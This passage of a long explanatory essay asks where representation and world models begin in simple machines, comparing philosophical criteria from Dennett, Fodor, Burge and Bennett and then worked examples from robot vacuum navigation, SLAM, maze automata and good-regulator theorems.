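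Dennett holds that a simple thermostat already has a representation, but one that fits a huge range of possible surroundings. Each addition to the thermostat narrows that range only a little, so he concludes that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it.

The photocell switch is at the bottom of this scale too, since it could just as well count boxes on a conveyor belt. A mapping vacuum's program could steer a small lawnmower but not run a boiler. The image classifier gives a mixed result, because its weights suit photographs of objects and little else, yet an engineer could connect its output to a gate, a camera or nothing at all. Dennett enriches both what his thermostat can detect and what it can do, and he doesn't discuss a machine with only the richer detection.

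Dennett concedes that the differences of degree are so great that understanding the inside of a simple system gives someone hardly any basis for understanding the inside of a human being. Part of the reason is what he calls combinatorial explosion. Adding ten per cent more inputs, or words to recognise, tends to multiply the complexity of the machinery. Adding three on/off photocells to a set of thirty-two, for example, multiplies the number of possible patterns by eight. An engineer who listed a response to every pattern would soon have to abandon the list for a different kind of design. A smooth series of behaviours can therefore require abrupt changes of mechanism, which Dennett's argument does not rule out.

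His opponents mostly accept that the additions are gradual. They object to his starting point, that the simple thermostat has a minimal representation instead of none.

### Responding to properties that no law mentions

If thermostats represent the temperature, perhaps other simple things represent their surroundings too. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (Silvers, 1989) describes the threat this posed to Jerry Fodor's view that thinking consists of operations on mental representations. Without a principled cut-off, Fodor would have had no good reason to deny that paper clips have such representations. He proposed a cut-off in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986).

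Fodor calls a property nomic if things fall under a law of nature because they have it. Light intensity is nomic, but being a crumpled shirt is not. Laws of nature apply to crumpled shirts because of their weight or chemical composition, and would apply in the same way to anything else with that weight or composition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Jerry A. Fodor* lists being an oddly shaped canteen and being to the left of one's favourite mug as further examples of non-nomic properties.

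Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, reconstructs the argument, using a man called Fred who irons his crumpled shirts. In outline, it runs:

1. People see crumpled shirts, and the fact that something is a crumpled shirt sometimes helps to explain what they do.
2. Being a crumpled shirt is non-nomic, so no law connects crumpled shirts directly with ironing.
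3. There could, however, be a law that connects *taking* something to be a crumpled shirt with ironing it.
4. To explain the ironing, we therefore need an internal state of Fred's that represents the thing as a crumpled shirt.

A paramecium, a single-celled organism, needs no such state to move away from bright light, because laws can directly connect the light's intensity to the organism's movement. Fodor thought the same was true of thermostats. Campbell interprets Fodor as proposing an exact criterion, that a system has representations if and only if it can respond selectively to non-nomic properties.

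This puts the photocell switch and the thermostat below the line, but the mapping vacuum seems to be above it. When the vacuum returns to a patch of floor it missed, the patch may be physically just like the floor around it, and no law of nature involves the property of not having been cleaned by this robot.

A classifier trained on photographs of clothing also seems to be above the line. Campbell thought it would be surprising if anyone could build a machine that gave a particular output when, and only when, it was near a crumpled shirt. If someone did, he added, being a crumpled shirt would turn out to be nomic after all, because the machine would establish a lawful link. Real classifiers make mistakes, so they don't show that the property is nomic. Campbell suggested that Fodor could say a detector that works most of the time picks up typical features of shirts, misses shirts that lack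 them, and responds to other things that have them, so the fact that something is a shirt doesn't explain the detector's success. But people also miss some shirts and mistake other things for shirts, so if this argument excludes the classifier, it seems to exclude Fred too.

Fodor did not claim to have a strict test for when a non-nomic property is involved, but he listed three signs. The creature may say that the thing has the property. It may respond in the same way to things that differ physically. Other creatures may respond differently to the same thing because their knowledge differs.

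A supermarket till shows all three signs. It charges less for goods on special offer and prints "special offer" on the receipt. The goods on offer may have nothing physical in common, and a till in another shop charges full price for the same tin. Special offers don't appear in any law of nature. Yet the till needs only a barcode reader and a list of prices, and few people would credit it with a mind. Silvers argues that counterexamples leave Fodor's case for his distinction inconclusive, and the till is at least a problem for that case.

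Fodor might answer that the till responds only to the stripes of the barcode and gets the rest from its list. Campbell shows that this answer threatens Fodor's own view, because it applies to Fred too. Fred's eyes respond to light from the shirt, and the light changes the state of his brain, which leads to the state that makes him fetch the iron. Every step depends on nomic properties, so we can explain each occasion without mentioning that the thing was a crumpled shirt. Campbell makes the same point with a road accident. Fred sees a car crash and calls for help. If the crash had been a film stunt, he might have made the same call for the same reasons, so the fact that the accident was real doesn't help explain the call.

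Campbell's second objection is that the criterion is circular. Suppose someone claims that paramecia respond to the sun, and that a paramecium which retreats from a lamp has mistaken the lamp for the sun. Being the sun is non-nomic, since another star with the same mass and output would have the same effects. Light intensity is enough to explain the retreat, but that doesn't distinguish the paramecium from Fred, because nomic properties are enough to explain his behaviour too. The only remaining difference is that one of Fred's internal states is a representation, which is what the criterion was supposed to establish. Campbell grants that Fodor's three signs separate people from paramecia, but argues that nobody could check whether the signs are reliable without already knowing which creatures have representations.

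### Tracking one thing through changing signals

Tyler Burge looked for the boundary in the science of vision. A review of his *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as accepting that the bodily machinery for sensing light varies smoothly from amoebas to people. But he holds that the difference between merely registering a stimulus and perceiving something marks a "cut in nature". His later book *Perception* (2022) treats perception as the most primitive type of representational mind.

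Burge holds that representation begins where scientists cannot explain what a system does without mentioning accuracy. A complete account of a simple thermostat describes the temperature, a part that responds to it and a switch. Adding that the thermostat's state is accurate when the room is cold would explain nothing more. Human vision is different because the same signal can have many causes. A one-centimetre insect 10 centimetres away takes up about 6 degrees of the field of view, and so does a 10-centimetre object one metre away, because the angle depends on size divided by distance. Vision scientists have to explain how the visual system settles on one of the possible causes, and why it sometimes settles on the wrong one.

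Burge thinks constancy makes the difference. Constancy is the capacity to represent something as the same despite large changes in the signals that reach the sense organs. A square table looks square from many angles, although its image on the retina is square from very few. He considers constancies sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. They don't require reasoning. The visual system works in ways that favour the usual causes of a signal, but Burge says it doesn't represent the principles it follows, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws.

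By this criterion, representation starts in animals much simpler than human beings. Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* quotes Peter Schulte's summary of research on frogs. Scientists at first thought that certain cells in the frog's retina, which respond strongly to small dark moving spots, were almost solely responsible for its feeding response, and nicknamed them "bug detectors". Experiments from the late 1960s onwards showed that frogs usually ignore small spots on the retina caused by large, distant objects, but respond to large spots caused by small, nearby ones. Frogs therefore respond to the object's real size. To do this, they have to combine the angle the object takes up in their field of view with some information about its distance, since a one-centimetre fly can take up 6 degrees or 3 depending on how far away it is.

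A photocell switch has no constancy, because its reading drops in the same way whether the light dims or a dark object moves in front of it. A thermostat's sensor has none either, because it registers only its own temperature, whether warm air or a patch of sunlight has heated it. A mapping vacuum does have constancy. If its scanner measures 3 metres to a wall and the robot then drives 1 metre towards it, the scanner measures 2 metres, but the program puts the wall in the same place on the map both times. The stored position can also be wrong, for example if the wheels slip.

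The image classifier is a less clear case. It can label a bicycle correctly in sun or shade and from the front or the side, which looks like constancy. But Burge's examples are properties such as shape, size and colour, and he holds that representing something as a piano or a teacup takes capacities beyond the perceptual system proper. A classifier might output "teacup" without tracking any object's shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly went by the shape, while the networks tended to go by the texture. When the researchers trained a network of the same design on pictures with scrambled textures, it relied much more on shape. Whether a classifier has anything like shape constancy may therefore depend on its training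 examples rather than its type.

The threshold unit that detects an edge is a much simpler machine, but it causes more trouble for Burge's criterion. It subtracts the right photocell's reading from the left one's and switches on if the difference exceeds 0.3. Suppose a white card that reflects 80% of the light is in front of the left cell, and a grey card that reflects 40% is in front of the right. In full light the readings are 0.8 and 0.4, so the unit switches on. In half the light they are 0.4 and 0.2, so it stays off, although the cards haven't changed.

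With the right cell's weight changed from −1 to −1.5 and the threshold from 0.3 to 0, the sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in full light and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 in half light, so the unit switches on in both. It switches on in any light, because dimming shrinks both terms in proportion and never changes which is larger. The unit therefore responds to one card being much paler than the other. But if both cards are white and a shadow halves the light on the right one, the unit wrongly switches on, as if that card were grey.

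Adams and Maher quote a definition of constancy as simply a stable response across varying conditions, and the adjusted unit meets it with two photocells and no new parts. The unit acquires constancy gradually as its threshold falls, and no threshold above 0 marks the point where constancy begins. With a threshold of 0.1, it detects the difference between the cards only when the light is above half strength. With a threshold of 0.05, it does so above a quarter of full strength, and with 0.01, above a twentieth.

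Burge could reply that the unit only compares two signals, and that talk of pale cards adds nothing to that description. This is plausible, but a long enough description could also explain the frog's visual system in terms of signals. Burge would then need to say how complicated such a description has to become before the explanation needs to mention accuracy. He could also require that a constancy serve the needs of a whole animal, since he connects perception with activities such as eating, navigating and mating. The line would then depend partly on how the system uses its constancies.

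Adams and Maher dispute the argument from constancy to representation. As they reconstruct it, a constancy mechanism has the function of indicating something in the world, such as the shape of a table, rather than the signal at the sense organ. Anything with that function can distinguish facts about the world from facts about the perceiver. On this argument, that ability is akin to telling reality from appearance, and anything that can do that has conditions under which it is accurate. Adams and Maher reject the comparison because the image on the retina is as real as the table, so a system that separates the two has only told one real thing from another.

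They also don't think that the mere possibility of error distinguishes constancies. Shivering has the function of indicating that a mammal's core temperature has dropped too far, and a mammal can shiver when its temperature is normal, yet shivering is a standard example of a response that does not represent anything. Burge distinguishes failures of function from inaccuracy. An animal may be fitter because its predator detector goes off too readily, even though the detector is often wrong. Similarly, a robot vacuum whose pet-waste threshold has been set low may often mistake dark socks for waste and steer around them, and its owner may prefer it that way.

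Adams and Maher propose a stricter requirement. A system answers to a standard in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it falls short of that standard. A window doesn't qualify, because it can't do anabout being open when someone says it should be shut. They argue that a constancy mechanism on its own can't change its behaviour in this way either, so at most it represents things in a derivative sense, as a signal does because two people have agreed on its meaning. By this requirement, the mapping vacuum arguably does better than the classifier. If the vacuum returns to a doorway and finds it half a metre from its place on the map, the program can correct the map. A classifier with fixed weights will keep making the same mistake with the same picture.

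### One mechanism or many

Jonathan Bennett shared much of Dennett's outlook, but thought he needed a rule to avoid attributing beliefs to thermostats. His *Folk-Psychological Explanations* considers a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. We could say it does what it thinks will keep the room at 68. We could also say its switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70. The second account covers everything the first does, without mentioning beliefs or goals, and Bennett concludes that we should reject the first as false.

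His unity condition turns this into a general requirement. We may explain a class of a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals only if two things are true:

- A single account covers the whole class, namely that each time the system did what it thought would get it a certain kind of thing, such as food.
- No single mechanical generalisation covers the same class. A mechanical generalisation links one kind of sensory input with one kind of movement, give or take a few adjustable settings.

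A chameleon that shoots its tongue at a fly seems to want the fly and to know how to get it. Bennett expects most people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they learn that one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's direction. The case is different for an animal that runs, digs, climbs or keeps still to get food, in response to all sorts of smells, sights and sounds. These episodes belong together because each time the animal had evidence that a certain action would bring it food. Someone who sees this can predict that it will go after a rabbit "somehow", which no single link between stimulus and movement would allow.

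Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition denies intentions to any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett answers that such a creature satisfies the condition if many different clues lead to the same movement. If one kind of stimulus always triggers the movement, he sees no strong reason to credit the creature with thoughts. Donald Davidson took Bennett to imply that a creature could lose its entitlement to beliefs when a scientist discovered its mechanism. Bennett replies that the entitlement depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anybody knows about it.

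Like the thermostat, the photocell switch fails the condition. So does a vacuum that follows an infrared beam to its charger, because one kind of signal guides one kind of steering. A mapping vacuum that returns to its charger from the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next receives different scanner readings and makes different turns, and the trips have little in common except their destination. Bennett defines mechanisms by kinds of input and movement, so strictly this vacuum passes, though an engineer might object that one route-finding routine handles every trip. But if that routine counted as a single mechanism, an animal whose brain used one general planning circuit might also fail. Whether the vacuum passes therefore depends on how broadly we describe the machinery.

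The image classifier fails Bennett's test because it has no goal. It outputs "bicycle" whatever happens next, and nothing it does is a way of getting anything. Its inputs are varied enough to meet his requirement, since photographs of bicycles have no simple pattern of pixels in common. A car that used the same classifier to avoid hitting people would have a better claim to represent the world, though the classifier itself would be no different.

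Bennett admits that his line is fuzzy. He rejects talk of beliefs where one mechanism does everything, accepts it where thousands are at work, and calls many cases in between "so-so". But *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) points out that on any scale of degree, some things can fall too low to count at all. Bennett's *Thoughtful Brutes* notes that tall men differ from short ones only in degree, yet some men are still tall. Dennett may be right that no particular addition turns a thermostat into something that represents the world. But just as a very short man isn't slightly tall, a plain thermostat need not represent the world slightly.

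### Where the lines fall

| Machine | Other jobs its states could serve | Responds to non-nomic properties | Has a constancy | Meets the unity condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photocell switch | very many | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | very many | no | no | no |
| Mapping vacuum | few | yes, such as "not yet cleaned" | yes, for the positions of walls | weakly |
| Image classifier | few for its input, many for its output | yes, if mistakes are allowed | depends on its training | no, because it has no goal |

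The three proposed boundaries all exclude the photocell switch and the thermostat, but this is weak evidence that the boundaries coincide, because almost any requirement beyond reacting to a single reading would exclude those two machines. The criteria give different results for less familiar machines. The adjusted pair of photocells has a constancy but fails the unity condition, because one mechanical rule covers everything it does. The supermarket till responds to special offers without having a constancy that Burge would recognise. The classifier does well on criteria about the variety of its inputs and badly on criteria about its goals.

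Constancy is the easiest of these properties for an engineer to check, by changing the light or moving the object and seeing whether the output stays the same. It is also the one the simplest machine can have, since the pair of photocells gains it when a threshold is lowered.

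## Reflexes, memory and maps

The mapping vacuum met most of the proposed tests for representation because it stores the layout of the rooms. The first Roombas cleaned the same sort of floors without storing one, and some simulated robots reach a hidden target with no memory. If internal state separates simple navigators from sophisticated ones, navigation should change once a machine has a certain amount or kind of it.

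### Cleaning without a map

The patent by Jones and Mass describes the robot's three main behaviours. To spiral, the robot keeps widening its turning circle so that each pass slightly overlaps the last. To follow a wall on its right, it veers right when a short-range infrared sensor loses the wall and left when the sensor finds it again, so it weaves along the edge. To bounce, it turns to a random heading away from whatever it has hit and drives on. All the behaviours run at once in the program, and turning away from a stair edge takes priority over the rest.

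VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes* traces these rules to the research of Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot. In the 1980s, most designers of mobile robots programmed them to build a model of their surroundings, plan a route on it, and then move. Brooks built his robots in layers that each connected sensors to motors. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things while the layer above made it wander. The upper layer could take over from the lower one, which otherwise kept working. He argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that looks again doesn't need an internal copy that may be out of date. Critics thought he rejected representation altogether. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its title with his best-known paper, quotes his reply that a robot can contain "representations which are partial models of the world".

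The patented vacuum keeps a very partial record of the room. In some versions, the program keeps a running average of the distance between bumps. Each new average is three-quarters of the old one plus a quarter of the latest distance. If the average is 1 metre and the robot then travels 3 metres before hitting anything, the new average is 1.5 metres. A high average suggests open floor, so the program starts another spiral. The average depends on the room and changes what the robot does, but it doesn't show where the furniture is.

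Jones and Mass specify a processor with 256 bytes of working memory. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)*, say the first Roomba had 512 bytes. Even 256 bytes would have left room for a simple map. A floor 5 metres by 4 metres, divided into 25-centimetre squares, has 320 squares, and recording whether each one is clean takes one bit per square, or 40 bytes. The robot couldn't have used such a map because it didn't know which square it was in.

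A robot can estimate its position by counting the turns of its wheels, a method called dead reckoning, but the wheels slip and the errors add up. If each of ten turns leaves the robot pointing 1 degree too far left, it will end its next 5-metre run almost 90 centimetres off course. Jones and Mass warn that a robot relying on dead reckoning will systematically miss parts of the floor. A poor position estimate can therefore be worse than none, since a robot that bounces at random will eventually cover the whole floor.

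Jones and Mass illustrate a weakness of random bouncing with two rooms joined by a narrow passage. They compare the robot to a gas released in one room, which takes a long time to spread to the other. The robot may run down its battery before it happens to enter the passage at the right angle. It is much more likely to find the opening if it follows the wall for a short distance after each bump. This requires only a switch between two behaviours and a record of how far the robot has followed the wall, not a map.

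### Finding a target with little or no memory

A cleaning robot only has to go everywhere. Reaching one particular place would seem to need more memory, especially if the robot can't see it. Govoni and Romanczuk tested this in *Visuospatial Navigation without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps* (2025), using simulated agents in a square arena with a hidden circular patch. Each agent had a handful of lines of sight, eight in many of the runs, and could detect only which of the four walls lay along each one. A small neural network used this view to set the agent's turn and speed, and it kept nothing from one moment to the next. An evolutionary program selected the networks that got their agents to the patch fastest.

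The agents learned to reach the patch from random starting points. Some travelled in straight lines and turned sharply when two adjacent corners appeared at particular angles, while others looped and spun as they drifted towards the patch. When Govoni and Romanczuk also gave agents the distance to each wall, a third kind appeared that went almost straight there. All three kinds are reflex machines. They can do without memory because the view differs from place to place, so they can get from the current view the information they would otherwise have to store in a map. However, training had fixed their response to each view for one patch in one arena, so if someone moved the patch, they would keep going to the old place.

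Engineers have designed robots that can reach a target in unfamiliar surroundings if they know its direction. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) surveys the methods, known as "bug algorithms". In the simplest, Com (short for "common sense"), the robot heads for the target, follows the edge of any obstacle it hits, and leaves the edge as soon as the way towards the target is clear. It stores nothing about the route, and some obstacles send it round the same loop for ever. In a variant called Com1, the robot stores one number, its distance from the target when it last hit an obstacle, and leaves the edge only at a point closer to the target than that. Each collision is therefore closer to the target than the last, so the robot can't return to the same collision point and repeat the loop.

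Bug1 stores a little more. It follows the obstacle all the way round to the place where it first hit it, keeping track of the point closest to the target. Then it goes back to that point by the shorter way and leaves. If the direct distance to the target is *D* and the obstacles the robot meets have perimeters *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its path is never longer than

*D* + 1.5 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …).

The factor of 1.5 comes from one full circuit plus at most half a circuit back. For a target 10 metres away and one obstacle 8 metres around, the limit is 22 metres.

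A robot using Bug2 leaves the obstacle when it again meets the straight line from the start to the target, at a point closer to the target. If the line enters and leaves the obstacle only once, the factor falls from 1.5 to 1 and the limit is 18 metres. The limit rises if the line crosses the obstacle more often, because the robot may then follow the same stretches of edge several times. Another method, Alg1, also stores earlier collision points, and the robot reverses direction when it returns to one. Alg1 finds shorter paths than Bug2 in some places, but McGuire and colleagues give its worst-case factor as 2, so extra memory doesn't improve every measure of performance.

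These methods need very little storage. On the 320-square floor, a robot can record a position in 9 bits, 5 for the column and 4 for the row, whereas the simple map needs 320. But several of the methods need an accurate position, which the first Roomba lacked. McGuire and colleagues tested a selection of bug algorithms on simulated robots in hundreds of computer-generated indoor layouts. Several kinds of sensor error worsened their performance, most noticeably drift in the dead-reckoned position. Methods that used more than one sensor to track progress towards the target coped better. A bug algorithm therefore saves memory only if something else, such as a beacon or a satellite signal, keeps the position estimate from drifting.

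### Building a map while using it

A robot without such outside help can correct its estimate of its position by observing its surroundings, provided it has a map of them. But to build that map, it needs to know its position. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimates both at once, in a repeated cycle of prediction and correction.

Suppose a vacuum's program places it 2.00 metres from the wall behind it, and the robot then drives 1 metre away from that wall. The wheel count predicts a distance of 3.00 metres, give or take 10 centimetres because of slipping. The scanner measures 2.90 metres, give or take 5. The program takes a weighted average in which each figure counts in proportion to one over the square of its uncertainty, so the scanner gets four times the weight of the wheels:

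(1 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.90) ÷ 5 = 2.92 metres.

The result has an uncertainty of about 4.5 centimetres, less than either figure alone. In SLAM, the wall's place on the map is uncertain too, so the correction changes the estimated positions of both the robot and the wall. Errors on the map are also linked. If the robot was 3 centimetres further left than it calculated when it mapped two chairs, both chairs are misplaced by 3 centimetres, and a better estimate of one chair's position improves the estimate of the other's.

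Many vacuums store the map as an occupancy grid, in which each square holds the probability that something is there. A new square might start at even odds. Suppose the scanner reports an obstacle 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. Each report of an obstacle then multiplies the odds by 4, and each report of free space divides them by 4. After two reports of an obstacle, the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. If someone then takes the obstacle away, two reports of free space bring the odds back to even, and two more bring them to 1 to 16, or about 6%, so the map reflects the change within a few scans.

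Small errors still build up when the robot travels through unfamiliar rooms. Loop closure removes most of them when the robot returns to a place it has already mapped. If it drives 30 metres around a flat and returns to a doorway that now seems to be 30 centimetres from its place on the map, the program can spread the correction along the whole route. It shifts the position recorded after 10 metres by about 10 centimetres and the one after 20 metres by about 20. But if the program confuses two similar doorways, the false match will distort a good map.

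Planning a route on the map is straightforward. To send the robot back to its charger, the program can label the charger's square 0, the free squares next to it 1, their unlabelled free neighbours 2, and so on across the floor. The robot then moves to a lower-numbered square at each step, which takes it to the charger by a shortest route on the grid.

Neato's vacuums made maps years before the Roomba did, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Neato BotVac Connected*. They used a spinning laser. The Roomba 980, released in 2015, used a low-resolution camera that picked out patterns of light and dark, according to CIO's *iRobot's new Roomba 980 vacuum features room-mapping technology and Wi-Fi*. MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015) reported that the 980 also drew on its other sensors, so it could keep going if a cat riding on top blocked the camera. It also noted that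 many experimental self-driving cars navigated by methods based on SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). The 980 used its map only to check that it had covered the floor, and deleted the map after each job. Later models keep their maps, and iRobot describes robots that store the layout with named rooms, return to the base when the battery is low, and resume where they left off.

Loop closure is the best candidate for a hard boundary in the history of the robot vacuum. The error in dead reckoning keeps growing as the robot travels, and better wheels only slow the growth. With loop closure, the robot recognises places it has been before and can reduce the error each time it returns to one, so the error stays limited as long as the robot works in the same rooms. But the limit depends on how reliably the program recognises places, and a robot in a long, bare corridor gets little benefit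 from loop closure.

### How much a planned route saves

The 5-metre by 4-metre room gives a sense of how much planning helps. Divided into 25-centimetre squares, the room is 20 squares long and 16 wide, for a total of 320. Each of the 16 rows has 19 links between adjacent squares, and each of the 20 columns has 15, so there are 304 + 300 = 604 links. A robot that starts in a corner and sweeps back and forth visits every square in 319 moves.

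Compare this with a random walk, in which the robot moves to one of the adjacent squares with equal probability at every step. In 1979 Romas Aleliunas and colleagues proved an upper limit on the expected time for such a walk to visit every one of *n* places joined by *m* links. First choose *n* − 1 links that are just enough to connect all the places. The expected time to go from one end of a link to the other and back is at most 2*m* steps, so a tour that crosses each chosen link in both directions takes at most

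2*m*(*n* − 1)

steps on average. For the room, that is 2 × 604 × 319 = 385,352, or 1,208 times as many moves as the sweep.

The figure greatly exaggerates the difference because the limit covers any arrangement of 320 places and 604 links, including ones with long dead ends. In an open room, the true average is in the thousands or low tens of thousands. A real vacuum also doesn't move in a random walk. A random walk often doubles back, so it typically needs about 400 steps to get 20 squares from its start, a distance the bouncing Roomba can cover in one straight run.

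Jones and Mass estimate that in a room without obstacles, a robot moving at random needs about five times as long as one following a perfect plan to be fairly sure of covering 98% of the floor. This matters when the battery is small, but it is a difference of degree. Furniture and separate rooms make random movement take longer, so how much a map helps depends as much on the home as on the robot.

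### Mazes that defeat any fixed memory

Mathematicians have proved what some kinds of memory can and can't do in a maze. They describe the searcher as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its next move and next state depend only on its present state and what it senses at its current position. The maze is a grid with walls, and the machine has a compass. According to *Graph Exploration* (2024), Claude Shannon designed a simple automaton that could explore any maze on a 5 by 5 grid. More than twenty years later, Lothar Budach proved that no finite automaton can explore every maze.

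A simpler case makes the result plausible. *Exploring Wedges of an Oriented Grid by an Automaton with Pebbles* (2023) considers a large region between two walls that spread apart. Away from the walls all the squares look the same, so the automaton's next state depends only on its present one. An automaton with 10 states must repeat a state within 10 moves. It then repeats the same sequence of moves until it meets a wall, and each repetition shifts its position by the same amount. It therefore either circles in place or travels along a narrow strip, leaving most of the region unexplored. In a finite maze, walls keep interrupting the pattern, which makes it much harder to prove Budach's result that for every automaton there is a maze with some part it never reaches.

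For every finite maze, there is some automaton that can search it, for example one with the complete route built into its states. But no single automaton can search them all. If its memory is doubled, there is still a more elaborate maze it can't search, so no finite amount of memory is enough to search every maze.

Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen proved that an automaton can get round this limit and search every maze if it has two pebbles that it can drop, recognise and pick up again. Hoffmann later proved that one pebble is not enough. A pebble lets the machine detect that it has returned to the same spot, which it couldn't do from the look of the squares. The distance between two pebbles can also store a number larger than the machine could count to internally. Without a compass, on arbitrary networks of junctions, no fixed number of pebbles is enough. *Automata with Nested Pebbles Capture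 First-Order Logic with Transitive Closure* states this result, and *Graph Exploration* reports that the number needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of junctions. This growth is extremely slow, because squaring the number of junctions adds only 1 to the double logarithm (in base 2).

Random choices also overcome the limit in finite mazes. The formula 2*m*(*n* − 1) is finite for every finite maze, so a random walker with no memory will eventually visit every square with probability 1, although it can't detect when it has finished. The randomness has to come from outside the automaton. If the program generated its "random" numbers by a fixed calculation in its own memory, the robot as a whole would still be a finite automaton and Budach's theorem would apply. The patented vacuum gets its approximately random numbers by reading the last digits of a fast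 timer when it needs them, so they depend on the unpredictable timing of its bumps.

Budach's theorem establishes a hard boundary in the strictest sense, between machines with fixed memory and machines whose memory can grow with the maze. But every machine in the series is on the fixed-memory side. The photocell switch has two possible states and the vacuum's 256 bytes allow 2^2,048, but neither machine can add memory. Nor can a driverless taxi, unless its makers let it store data elsewhere without limit.

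### Whether a good controller must contain a model

A map records where things are, but a robot also needs to predict what will happen when it moves. A world model is internal information that a machine could use to make such predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to many things, from equations of motion to programs that generate video, and that a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. By this standard, a mapping vacuum has a world model, because its program can work out from its map and position that driving forward 50 centimetres will bring the vacuum to the sofa.

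In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, two control theory researchers, published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is about a regulator that responds to the state of a system so as to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that, of the regulators that do this best, the simplest always respond in the same way to the same state, and they counted this fixed pairing of states with responses as a model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the thermostat or the bump-and-turn vacuum needs a world model.

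Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, so it doesn't support the word "every" in the original paper's title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the "model" could even be a single response to every state. For example, a night light that is always on keeps a corridor lit day and night. The outcome is perfectly predictable and the regulator is as simple as possible, but the light carries no information about the time of day.

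Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which does cover every good regulator. They consider an agent with internal states, an environment, and a "good set" of situations that an observer wants the agent to maintain. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of situations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. They show that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently as readings come in, and always believing that its goal is met. The proof assumes discrete time steps and no randomness.

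A thermostat shows how the interpretation works. Suppose the room warms by 1 degree a minute with the boiler on and cools by 1 degree a minute with it off. The thermostat switches the boiler on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and the good set is 18 to 22 degrees. Once the cycle is running, each minute with the boiler on starts with the room at 19 or 20 degrees, and each minute with it off starts with the room at 20 or 21. The observer can therefore treat the "on" state as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees.

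After a minute of heating, someone with that belief would expect 20 or 21. If the thermostat reads 21, it switches to "off", which stands for "20 or 21", so the belief is true. If it reads 20, it stays "on", which stands for "19 or 20". This is also true, though vaguer than it could be given the reading, and the theorem allows an agent to forget detail like this.

A doorstop also satisfies the theorem. It has only one state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They put a detective whose beliefs change with each clue at the other extreme. They suggest that Braitenberg's vehicles and many other artificial creatures are in between, because these creatures rely partly on their own changing states and partly on how their surroundings behave.

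The theorem therefore doesn't separate machines that have models from machines that don't. It could support a scale of how far a machine's states vary with its environment, but Virgo and colleagues don't define a way to measure this. Their work formalises Dennett's idea of a stance, and the result depends partly on the observer's choices. Someone who picks a different good set may attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

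### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, set a stricter requirement. They ask whether someone who knows only how an agent acts on different goals could work out the true probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Their theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for the outcomes of each action. The agent sees the full state and never acts at random. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in sequence, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals. The agent's failure rate, *δ*, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With *δ* = 0.1, its probability of achieving any goal up to depth *n* is at least 90% of the best possible probability for that goal.

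The procedure for recovering the probabilities relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot's forward command gets it over a raised door sill 70% of the time. An investigator tells the robot that it can succeed either by turning left and then getting over the sill at most 50 times in 100 attempts, or by turning right and then getting over it more than 50 times in 100. A competent robot turns right, since it should expect about 70 successes. If the investigator replaces 50 with 90, it turns left. By trying other numbers, the investigator finds that the choice switches near 70 and concludes that the command works about 70% of the time. The investigator only needs to see the first turn, so the robot never has to make the hundred attempts.

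If the true probability of some result is *p*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

For the door sill (*p* = 0.7) and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68 percentage points |
| 11 | 22 percentage points |
| 101 | 6.8 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2.2 percentage points |

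The result still applies to an agent with a low success rate if it can manage long sequences. With a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 1,001, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points. The proof needs only a small set of either-or goals like the ones above, rather than every possible goal, so an agent that learns to do well on a few simple kinds of task may acquire enough information to plan for many others.

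A second theorem concerns short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be met by the next state. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, nobody can work out any of the probabilities from its behaviour. If it prefers forward to left, we can conclude only that forward is at least as likely to work, since both actions might succeed 99% of the time or almost never.

Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

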